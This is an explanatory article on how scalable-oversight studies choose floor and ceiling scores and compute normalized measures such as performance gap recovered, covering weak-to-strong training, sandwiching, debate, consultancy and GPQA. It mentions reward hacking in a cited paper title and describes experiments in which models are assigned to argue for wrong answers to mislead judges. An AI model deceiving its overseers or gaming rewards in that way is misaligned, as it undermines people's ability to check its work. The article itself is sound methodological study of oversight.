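# Choosing Reference Ceilings and Normalized Scores in Oversight Benchmarks

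## How a floor and a ceiling turn raw scores into a fraction of progress

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that develops methods for supervising AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. The supervisor may be a person checking a program too long to read, or a small language model grading the work of a larger one. To test whether a method helps, researchers compare the score it produces with a low reference score, the floor, and often with a high one, the ceiling. Many then report the fraction of the distance between the two that the method covered. This fraction depends on the choice of floor and ceiling as well as on the method.

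The experiments use tasks with known answers, even though the methods are meant for tasks where nobody has the answers, because a researcher who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones cannot tell whether the supervision worked. The experimenter withholds the correct answers (the ground truth, or gold labels) from the supervisor under test and uses them afterwards to mark the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) compares the supervisors in such a test to people facing more capable future models. Both must work with a knowledgeable but untrustworthy system and have no straightforward way to check it, but in the test, experts can catch the mistakes before they do any damage. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics problems because a program can check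 the final answer, and withholds those answers from the training method being studied. The paper notes that anyone who had such answers in real use would simply train on them.

### Four kinds of experiment

Weak-to-strong training uses a small model in place of the human supervisor. Researchers train the small model on correct answers, have it label new examples, and train a larger model (the strong student) on those labels, including the wrong ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an OpenAI study of this set-up, argues that the larger model may already have learned most of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to draw out that knowledge, which is called elicitation.

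Sandwiching uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the result at the end. Cotra (2021) proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* and gave the example of people who cannot program trying to train a coding model as well as professional engineers could.

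*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models argue before a judge. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Each debater has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case, and the hope is that a judge who could not have found those flaws alone will still choose correctly. The original proposal let the debaters pick their answers, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) assigned them opposing ones, as did many later experiments.

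In consultancy, a single model, rather than two debaters, argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. In random consultancy, the experimenter assigns the model the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used the random version to imitate a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the raters cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

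Debate and consultancy experiments need a floor because judges often know something already. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore asked judges for an answer before showing any arguments. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after a debate, and from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Without the first answers, 57.6% would look like a poor result on a two-option question.

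### The formula

Write *s* for the score achieved, *f* for the floor and *c* for the ceiling. The normalized score is

r = (s − f) / (c − f)

The numerator is the gain over the floor, and the denominator is the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly. A strong student trained on its labels answers 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels answers 90%. The gap is 30 points, the student gained 15 of them, and r is 0.50. With these references, r is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns and colleagues introduced PGR, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still used it as its measure of success.

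An r of 0 means the student matched the floor, and an r of 1 means it matched the ceiling. The value can also be below 0 or above 1. A student that scored 54% would get −0.20, and one that scored 93% would get 1.10.

Both cases occur in practice. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) applies the same formula to agents playing ProcGen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. On the training levels of one game, CoinRun, an agent pressing buttons at random had a normalized score of −0.41. The floor for that game is 5 points, the score of an agent that learned to play without seeing the screen, while random play earned only about 3. The negative value therefore partly reflects a floor set above the score of random play. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports on reward models, which score the quality of other models' responses. When the test data came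 from the same source as the training data, reward models trained on weak labels with the paper's own method scored on average 0.11 percentage points higher than those trained on gold labels. This gives a normalized score just above 1, but the margin is small enough that chance could account for it.

The formula also assumes that the ceiling lies clearly above the floor. If the two are equal, r is undefined, and if they are close, small sampling errors in any of the three scores can change r greatly.

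Researchers accept these complications because raw gains are hard to compare across tasks. A five-point gain covers most of the gap between floor and ceiling when they are six points apart, but only an eighth of it when they are forty points apart. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles and a reward-modeling task to test pairs of models whose training compute differed by up to several orders of magnitude. A common scale let them take a median across datasets and check whether the recovered share of the gap grew or shrank as the student got larger.

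Game-playing researchers had faced the same problem a decade earlier. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a platform for testing agents on Atari games, first tries dividing each agent's score by that of a random player. In Freeway, the random player scores almost nothing, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent got above 1. As an alternative, the paper uses the range of scores from 37 very simple agents, which gives every game both a floor and a ceiling. This ceiling is far below the best possible score, so a good agent should exceed it.

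### Changing the floor, the ceiling or the metric

The student in the invented example always answers 75% of the questions correctly. Its normalized score can still take many values:

| Floor | Ceiling | Scale | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (weak supervisor) | 90% (strong model trained on correct labels) | accuracy | 0.50 |
| 60% | 80% (the same, after a poor training run) | accuracy | 0.75 |
| 72% (strong model before training) | 90% | accuracy | 0.17 |
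| 60% | 100% (perfect score) | accuracy | 0.38 |
| 60% | 90% | log-odds | 0.39 |

Lowering the ceiling to 80% raises r to 0.75, although the student is as good as before. Researchers could get an 80% ceiling by stopping the run on correct labels too early or tuning it badly. If they put effort into the new method but not into the ceiling, the method's r will be too high.

If the strong model could already answer 72% of the questions before training, the weak labels added 3 points out of a possible 18. The ratio r measures how far the student surpassed its supervisor when the floor is 60%, and how much the training improved the strong model when the floor is 72%. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and readers can't tell whether it has if a paper reports only the supervisor's score. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a mathematical analysis of weak-to-strong training,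 adds a second ratio for this reason. It compares the student with the same strong model trained directly on whatever correct labels are available. If the directly trained model does better, using the weak supervisor wasn't worthwhile.

The untrained model sometimes scores below its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports averages over 180 training runs: 75.1% for the untrained student, 79.2% for the weak supervisor, 82.5% for the student after weak-to-strong training, and 86.3% for the strong model trained on correct answers. With these averages, the formula gives 0.46 if the floor is the supervisor and 0.66 if it is the untrained student. Using the untrained student as the floor raises the result here, although it lowered the result for the invented student.

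Two fractions calculated from different floors are easy to mistake for the same measure, as a case from August 2026 shows. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Ordinary training, with no opponent to criticize the solutions, peaked at 72.6% accuracy, debate training at 74.7%, and training on correct answers at 77.3%. The paper reports this as "45% performance gap recovered", with ordinary training as the floor. Burns and colleagues defined performance gap recovered (PGR) with the weak supervisor as the floor, and the judge model in the 2026 experiment solved 66.7% of the same problems on its own. With 66.7% as the floor, debate training gets 0.76 and ordinary training 0.56. The advantage of debate is 2.1 percentage points under either floor. Kenton and colleagues call it small in absolute terms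 and put more weight on the finding that accuracy held up under debate as training went on, while it declined under ordinary training.

Changes of units are harmless if they are linear. Multiply every score by *a* and add *b*, and the *b* drops out of both differences while the *a* cancels:

((as + b) − (af + b)) / ((ac + b) − (af + b)) = (s − f) / (c − f)

Counting errors instead of correct answers therefore doesn't change r. In the invented example, the supervisor errs on 40% of the questions, the student on 25% and the ceiling model on 10%. The student has removed 15 of the 30 points of error between the supervisor and the ceiling, so r is still 0.50. Correcting a two-option test for lucky guesses, so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100, also leaves r at 0.50.

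A curved transformation does change r. One that statisticians often use is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The floor of 60% becomes 0.41, the student's 75% becomes 1.10 and the ceiling of 90% becomes 2.20. r falls to 0.39 because log-odds stretch the scale near 100%. Going from 75% to 90% eliminates three fifths of the remaining errors, whereas going from 60% to 75% eliminates fewer than two fifths, so the 15 points the student has yet to gain count for more than the 15 already gained.

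*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is about the gap between models built on large and small budgets, but its argument also applies here. Researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, but a metric can do that even if the distances between its scores have no particular meaning. One alternative the paper discusses is to count orders of magnitude in the error rate, or "nines of reliability". On that scale, the invented student recovers 0.34 of the gap between floor and ceiling. The right scale depends on the use. Counting points of accuracy makes sense if each wrong answer does the same amount of harm, and counting nines makes sense if the user needs long unbroken runs of correct answers.

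Switching from accuracy to log-odds can change how results on different tasks rank, although it cannot change which of two methods is ahead on a single task with fixed references. Suppose the invented experiment includes a second task, with a floor of 30%, a score of 48% and a ceiling of 70%. In accuracy, r is 0.45 on this task and 0.50 on the original, so the original ranks higher. In log-odds, r is still 0.45 on the second task but only 0.39 on the original, so the order reverses. This is awkward because comparing results across tasks was the main reason for normalizing.

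### What a ceiling can stand for

In oversight experiments, "ceiling" can mean the best possible score on the test, the best score the model could reach, or the score the model reaches under better supervision. The same value of r supports a different claim in each case.

The best possible score is normally 100%, or less if some of the gold labels are wrong. It does not depend on anyone's training run, which is an advantage. But if a student gets 0.38 of the way to a perfect score, r does not show whether the student was poorly supervised or was not capable of more.

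Most researchers would like to know the best this model can do, since oversight is supposed to bring out abilities the model already has. Burns and colleagues described their ceiling as corresponding, intuitively, to "everything the strong model knows". Nobody can measure that directly. They measured the model's score after training on correct labels, and some other way of training the same model might always do better. *Great Models Think Alike* looked at the questions that the model trained on correct answers got wrong and the weak supervisor got right. The weak-to-strong student answered 42.2% of these correctly, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed from the supervisor to the student. Some of it may be ordinary variation between training runs, since two runs of one model rarely fail on exactly the same questions. The paper's revised ceiling, which adds what the supervisor could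 contribute, is 89.2%. With the supervisor as the floor, this lowers r from 0.46 to 0.33.

The score under better supervision is a more modest ceiling, and it is the one the experiments measure. Cotra wanted non-experts to match a model trained on expert feedback. In weak-to-strong training, correct labels replace the experts. A value of 1 then means that the weak supervision worked as well as the better supervision, and values above 1 are possible.

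Anthropic describes its scale in both of the last two ways. The main text defines 1 as the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver, and a chart caption defines it as fully matching a model trained on ground-truth labels. The difference hardly matters at 0.23, the human researchers' score in that study, but it matters at 0.97, the AI agents' best score. Under the first definition, a score of 0.97 means the model has almost no room to improve, while under the second, it could still improve by an unknown amount.

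A ceiling based on better supervision requires a better supervisor, and Cotra asked what would happen once a model surpassed every human at some task, such as picking stocks, so that no expert could provide the reference. One suggestion was to give both experts and ordinary people the best available AI assistance and see whether the models they trained behaved alike. Another was to wait a year to see how share prices moved, then train one model on those outcomes and use it as the standard for a model trained on the judgments of assisted analysts.

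## Sandwiching: expert performance as the ceiling

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) begins with the example of health advice. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on far more medical text than the people who answer health questions on Reddit had read, but it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user would. Cotra asked how people who know less than such a model could get its best advice, and how they could tell when they had succeeded.

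The proposal covers "fuzzy" tasks, for which no simple program can score the output. Translation is one, but Go is not, because its rules determine who won and a model can train on that result alone. In one of Cotra's examples, people fluent in both English and French first train a model to translate between them, using demonstrations and feedback. People who know one language well and the other barely or not at all then try to train a model that translates equally well. They may have other models explain things to them, or split the work into small pieces. The ceiling is the expert-trained model's score, which may be higher or lower than the experts' own score.

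Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure with three roles. The non-expert participants understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of what the task requires but does much worse than the experts when simply asked for answers. The expert evaluators can do the task and judge the results.

In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to get reliable work from the model and stop when they are convinced they have it. The experts then compare the result with a model they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and rerun the inner loop until they can judge whether any method of that type is good enough and how much harm its failures would do. They want a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because no expert will be there to correct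 it in real use. Since the non-experts decide when to stop, the design tests whether they can both get good answers and recognize them.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of sandwiching. Participants could only chat with a finished model, not train it, and answer keys from existing tests replaced the expert evaluators. Using answer keys made the experiment much cheaper but removed the ceiling that the design called for. Without experts, the researchers could not measure how well the model would have done under expert supervision, as they acknowledge.

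One task used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams, from high school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had no time limit on MMLU but only five minutes for each QuALITY question, so they could not read the whole story.

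The data-labeling company Surge AI supplied ten people, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without any help, including web search. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained on human ratings to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation to get a fresh answer. On MMLU, they learned to trust its facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, restarting in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On QuALITY, participants asked for quotations and looked for them in the story.

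The participants saw the correct answer after each question, which people supervising a model on a question with no known answer could not. This feedback probably taught them little about the material, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the questions to the second.

The researchers also tested the model without people. They had it answer directly, answer after seeing five solved examples (on MMLU only), and reason step by step 20 times, with a second model picking the best attempt. The majority votes in the table give more weight to more confident participants.

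| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided person (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unaided people, majority vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, direct answer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, after five solved examples | 61.9% | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

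The participants' scores come from four of the five people on each task. The fifth person's unaided score, 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, was higher than the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded these two people because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who know less than the model. Excluding them fits the design but lowers the floor. With all five people, the unaided averages would have been about 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY. The paper does not give the two people's scores with the assistant, so it is unclear how including them would have changed the fraction of the gap recovered.

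### Where the expert figures came from

Nobody had measured the 90% ceiling for MMLU. The test's creators had hypothesized it as the score of a committee of experts, and Bowman and colleagues knew of no earlier scores from human annotators on the test. The average person with the model would have closed 0.65 of the gap between the unaided score and the ceiling if the true figure were 85%, and 0.48 if it were 95%.

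The 93.5% for QuALITY was measured with readers who had no five-minute limit. QuALITY questions are meant for any college-educated adult fluent in English, so the "experts" on this task were readers with enough time. The comparison therefore shows how far a chat assistant can make up for lost reading time. That is a fair oversight question, but it is different from whether an assistant can make up for missing expertise.

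On both tasks, the expert figure comes from experts working without the model. The original design called for experts to supervise the model, and together they might have done better than either alone.

The only high human scores measured under the experiment's own conditions came from the two excluded participants. With their unaided scores as the ceilings and the unaided averages as the floors, one person with the model recovered 0.68 of the gap on MMLU and 0.70 on QuALITY, compared with 0.55 and 0.63 using the published expert figures. These two participants make a poor reference because the researchers noticed them for their high scores, but the comparison gives an idea of how much the result depends on the ceiling.

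### The same result from two floors

Bowman and colleagues reported differences in percentage points and did not normalize them. The fractions below normalize their scores, using the published expert figures as ceilings. In the row for unaided people, the floor is the unaided average for one person and the unaided vote for a vote.

| Floor | MMLU, one person | MMLU, vote | QuALITY, one person | QuALITY, vote |
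|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Model, direct answer | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The paper's introduction reports that people with the model beat the model by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided performance by up to 36. Both numbers are correct, but they come from different comparisons. The 10-point gain compares one person using the model with the model's best of 20 attempts, and is 0.40 of the gap on MMLU and 0.37 on QuALITY. The 36-point gain compares majority votes with and without the model on QuALITY, and is 0.83 of the gap. One person's gain over unaided work on QuALITY was 28 points.

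The paper's summary that the method "does not succeed fully, but the results are encouraging" fits every row of the table. But readers can't tell from the 36 points alone that the average participant closed well under half the gap between the best model result and the experts.

The unaided human score is the right floor for measuring whether the assistant helped people, but measuring whether people added anything to the assistant requires the model's best score without them. On MMLU, this second floor is a little too high for a strict sandwiching experiment because the best-of-20 prompts included five questions with correct answers, which the non-experts are not supposed to have.

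The samples were also small. The 12-point gain in the MMLU vote compares two separate sets of 100 questions, so its standard error is about 6 points, and the corresponding normalized score of 0.50 could easily have been 0.3 or 0.7.

These fractions don't measure whether the participants knew when they were right. With the assistant, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY, 88% of the answers with that confidence were correct. In a full sandwiching experiment, people this overconfident might well have ended the inner loop too early.

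### GPQA and its experts

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023 as a test for experiments of this kind, and they had both experts and non-experts answer its questions. Specialists wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard to answer with a search engine. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right after an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access, while people who held or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field got 65%.

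Experts therefore disagreed with the answer key on about a third of the questions. A second figure, 74%, discounts some of these disagreements, but later accounts differ on which. *Sanity Checks* says the 74% figure leaves out questions the experts found to be flawed. labindex, an unsigned index of AI benchmarks, says it discounts clear mistakes the experts recognized afterwards, which matches the GPQA paper's abstract. If the questions were flawed, 74% would be the better estimate of what experts can do on valid questions. But if the experts made mistakes, 65% is their actual performance, and 74% is what they might score without the clearest ones.

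Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *Sanity Checks*, the subset keeps the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Under that rule, the experts would have scored 100% on the subset, but labindex gives their accuracy as 81.3%, so some questions probably entered under a looser rule. Either rule raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts', so the 65% and 34% from the full set are the wrong references for Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a widely used leaderboard, still gives them as the human scores for Diamond.

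When GPQA came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, between the two groups but barely above the non-experts. By autumn 2026, the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded on Diamond was 96.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the full-set human scores as floor and ceiling, this gives a normalized score of 2.01, or 1.56 if the ceiling is 74%. The model is 15 points ahead of the experts even if their score is 81.3%, the figure labindex gives.

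Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) page, on which the top two models both scored above 95%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models now exceed 90% on MMLU as well, which puts them above the expert score that Bowman and colleagues used.

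### When the model passes the experts

In 2022, a participant who copied the assistant's direct answers would have scored 57% on MMLU, so participants had to catch many of its mistakes to reach 75%. Someone who copies GPT-6 Astra's answers to GPQA Diamond today would score about 96%, far above the experts, without judging anything. A high normalized score in this case is not evidence of good oversight. A person can gain at most about four points by catching the model's errors, and in some later experiments, people with an accurate model did worse than the model alone.

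Some of those four points may not be real errors. According to labindex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or some 16, may be invalid, yet a model scoring 96.3% gets only about seven wrong. Either the estimate is too high or the model agrees with the answer key on several of the doubtful questions, perhaps because the intended answer is still the most likely of the four options. With so few wrong answers, a handful of invalid questions could determine how much room for improvement appears to remain.

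The experts can also no longer reliably evaluate the model. When an expert who is right 65% of the time disagrees with a model that is right 96% of the time, the model is usually correct. GPQA still works as a test of accuracy because it has an answer key fixed in advance. Cotra's fuzzy tasks, such as health advice, often have no answer key, so without experts who can reliably judge the model's work, the outer loop has nothing to compare the result with.

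One remedy is to use a weaker model, or to put a small model in the non-experts' place, as OpenAI did in its weak-to-strong experiments. Both restore the gap, but neither studies people supervising the most capable systems. Another remedy is to make the model argue for wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that debate does this by design, so even a normally helpful model gives participants misleading arguments. People can then no longer do well by copying the model, even if it is accurate when asked directly.

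Harder tasks would also help. Epoch AI suggests tests that use images, take much longer, or ask for work that is hard to grade. It also suggests tasks beyond human ability, such as unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. These problems have reliable ground truth but no expert score to use as a ceiling. Experts remain useful for hard-to-grade work as long as they can still tell good work from bad. Epoch AI's example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as those of the human contestants.

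Cotra thought researchers might be able to do most of the work before models passed the experts. If the same tools helped people at several skill levels and in several fields, there would be no particular reason to expect the tools to fail once the model became slightly better than the best human. This argument is reasonable for a small step, but it needs experiments at several skill levels, and Bowman and colleagues tested only one group on each task. A 15-point lead over the experts is also larger than a small step.

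Cotra also suggested a check that needs no expert score. Researchers could build interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and try them on AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human. If professional players learned something new about the game from them, experts in other fields might later use similar tools to judge whether a model was doing its best.

### Experts as graders in a 2026 study

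In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (February 2026), Zhou, Xi and colleagues applied sandwiching to people who want an AI system to build a website but cannot describe exactly what they need. Their tool divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". Earlier answers shape later questions, and at the end a strong model writes a requirements document describing what the website should do.

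To score these documents, the researchers started from real websites. For each of 37 test cases, a language model wrote a target document and broke it into a checklist. The alignment score is the share of the checklist that the new document satisfies. With GPT-5 as the writer, the tool scored 0.670, an ordinary conversation scored 0.503, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which received only the user's opening request, scored 0.481.

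Zhou and colleagues define the expert as someone who evaluates the result without doing the task, and treat this evaluation as an "approximate upper bound" on what correct supervision could achieve. They also write that the gap between non-expert and expert supervision can be used to measure the effect of an oversight method. Their experiments do not measure this gap, because no expert took the user's place. In most of them, a language model graded the results from the checklist, rather than a human expert. Human annotators reviewed the checklists and found only 0.5% of the items unreasonable, and human judges scored some of the finished websites.

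Even a good grader cannot replace a measured ceiling. A score of 1 means that the document satisfies the whole checklist, and an experienced software designer using the same tool might fall well short of that. With GPT-5, the tool's score is 0.34 of the way from the floor, the ordinary conversation, to 1. The tool recovered 0.56 of the gap between the floor and an expert user if the expert would have scored 0.80, and 0.85 of it if the expert would have scored 0.70. The paper reports no expert's score to support the abstract's claim that the tool lets non-experts produce "expert-level" documents.

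The abstract also reports a 54% improvement in alignment, but that figure depends on the choice of baseline. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the tool scored 0.554 and an ordinary conversation scored 0.359, which gives the 54% relative gain. The gain is 19% over Google's own coding tool, Gemini CLI, which scored 0.464 without asking the user anything. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tool narrowly beat Claude Code, 0.618 to 0.597.

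The users in these tests were simulated as well, with a language model playing a non-expert who had access to the target document. When annotators answered the same questions as the simulator, the simulator matched their agreed answers 68% of the time, while the annotators matched one another 72% of the time. In the only test of the tool with a real user, one person worked through ten cases, and the scores rose as the person answered more questions.

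One part of the study comes closer to Cotra's comparison. Zhou and colleagues trained the question-asking model once with a reward based only on the simulated user's reactions and once with an added "expert" reward for matching the target document. With GPT-5 as the writer, the average score was 0.616 before training, 0.629 with the user's reward alone and 0.659 with both rewards. If the score before training is the floor and the score with both rewards is the ceiling, the user's reward alone recovered 0.30 of the gap. That fraction is unreliable because the gap is only 0.043. The expert reward also came, again, from a language model that could see the target.

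## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments: training on correct labels as the ceiling

Bowman and colleagues took their ceilings from published estimates because measuring expert supervision requires experts. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues avoided the need for experts by using models instead of people. They trained the same strong model twice, once on a weak supervisor's labels and once on correct labels, and used the second score as the ceiling. They usually reported performance gap recovered (PGR) as a percentage, so a PGR of 50% is an r of 0.50.

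The language models all came from the GPT-4 family. They had been pretrained to predict text, but OpenAI had not yet trained them to follow instructions. The largest was GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and the smallest was trained with roughly ten million times less computing power. The family does not include the released GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so "GPT-2-level" means a family member about as capable as GPT-2.

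### Training data and tasks

Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half, keeping questions about the same passage in the same half. They trained the weak supervisor on the first half with correct labels. The supervisor then labeled the second half for the strong student, giving each example a probability instead of a yes or no.

The 22 language datasets covered ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects. The researchers turned them into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game and had to write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, and the test had 5,000. The reward-modeling task was to predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred, using data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

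### Results on language, chess and reward modeling

On the language tasks, plain training on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even when a very small model supervised a very large one. The largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with both student size and supervisor size.

The best results came from an added technique, the confidence loss. Plain training penalizes the student for departing from the weak label. The confidence loss also penalizes it for departing from its own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

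loss = (1 − α) · CE(prediction, weak label) + α · CE(prediction, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a label. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The loss therefore penalizes a student less for disagreeing with the supervisor when the student strongly favors a different answer.

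With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper's introduction reports a higher starting point for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, which recovered about half of the gap with plain training and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. When EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tried several modifications on small open models, only a version of this loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

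The technique also relies on the researchers having balanced the "yes" and "no" answers, because it moves the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". Burns and colleagues found that this balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models but helped significantly in a few. They also report that related confidence losses did badly on very unbalanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, count balanced training data among the features that can make such tests too optimistic. They tried techniques from two related approaches, training without labels and training only on easy examples, and none did reliably well on datasets built to lack these features.

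In chess, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap, while a student only slightly larger than its supervisor could recover more than 40% of it. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, but larger students did not necessarily play worse. Under the smallest supervisors, students' accuracy stayed roughly flat as they grew, while larger models trained on correct labels did better, which widened the gap.

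Burns and colleagues improved on this by bootstrapping. The small model supervised a somewhat larger one, which supervised a still larger one, which supervised the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles, so the bootstrapped students also depended on more data. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

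Reward modeling had the worst results. Plain training usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward models score between about 60% and 72% in the charts of the 2024 conference version of Burns et al., so the whole gap is at most 12 points, and 10% of it is about one point of accuracy.

For the language tasks, the accuracies appear only in charts that identify the datasets by number instead of name. Readers can't work out the median PGR from the median accuracies, because the dataset with the middle accuracy need not be the one with the middle PGR. A dataset whose floor and ceiling are five points apart counts as much toward the median as one with a thirty-point gap.

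### A better student with a lower PGR

Burns and colleagues report every score used to calculate the PGR in an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, had learned from unlabeled images using a method called DINO. The researchers left these models unchanged and trained only a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each model's internal activations. They used 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

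| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student, trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Ceiling, trained on correct labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Gain over the supervisor | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | 7.1 points | 18.3 points |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

The ViT student is 3.5 points more accurate than the ResNet student, but its PGR is 16 points lower because its gain is less than twice as large and its gap is more than two and a half times as large. It would have needed about 67.2% accuracy to match the ResNet student's PGR.

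The ViT student is the better choice for classifying photographs when only AlexNet's labels are available. Its accuracy is 64.2%, compared with 63.7% for the ResNet trained on correct labels, so switching to the better model raised accuracy slightly more than correcting the labels did. PGR is more useful for measuring how much of a model's ability goes unused under weak supervision. Training on AlexNet's labels instead of correct ones lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 3.0 points and the ViT's by 10.7. That loss could keep growing as models improve, even while each new student is more accurate than the last.

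The reversal disappears if both students are measured against the same ceiling. With a ceiling of 74.9%, the ResNet student recovers 22% of the gap and the ViT student still recovers 41.5%. Normalized scores always rank students in the same order as raw accuracy when the floor and ceiling are fixed, so the order can change here only because the students have different ceilings.

If PGR rises with the size of the student model and the ceiling rises too, as it did on most language tasks, the students' accuracy must also be rising. When PGR falls with size, as it did in chess, their accuracy may be rising, staying the same or falling.

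### Is the ceiling "everything the strong model knows"?

The 2024 version of the paper compares the ceiling to "parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge stored in a model's weights, whereas the earlier version equated it with "everything the strong model knows". Both versions describe the ceiling as the strong model applying its full capabilities to the task.

OpenAI's results suggest that the ceiling is sometimes too low. On some language datasets, larger models trained on correct labels did worse than smaller ones. A larger model from the same family presumably doesn't know less, so training on correct labels must have failed to bring out some of what it knew. Predictions also depend on which examples are used for training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that about 10% of predictions changed when models trained on a different half of the correctly labeled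 data. If one run gets a question right and the other gets it wrong, neither run alone can show whether the model knew the answer.

The training method makes a larger difference. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared linear probes with finetuning, which adjusts the whole model. With correct labels, the probes averaged 72% and finetuning averaged 82%. Finetuning the model on weak labels and then training a probe on correct ones gave 78%. All three scores come from a strong model trained with access to correct labels, so a researcher could have used any of them as the ceiling.

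Suppose that on these tasks a weak supervisor scored 62% and its student 70%. These two figures are invented, but the ceilings are the measured ones:

| Ceiling | Accuracy | Student's PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on correct labels | 72% | 80% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe on correct labels | 78% | 50% |
| Finetuning on correct labels | 82% | 40% |

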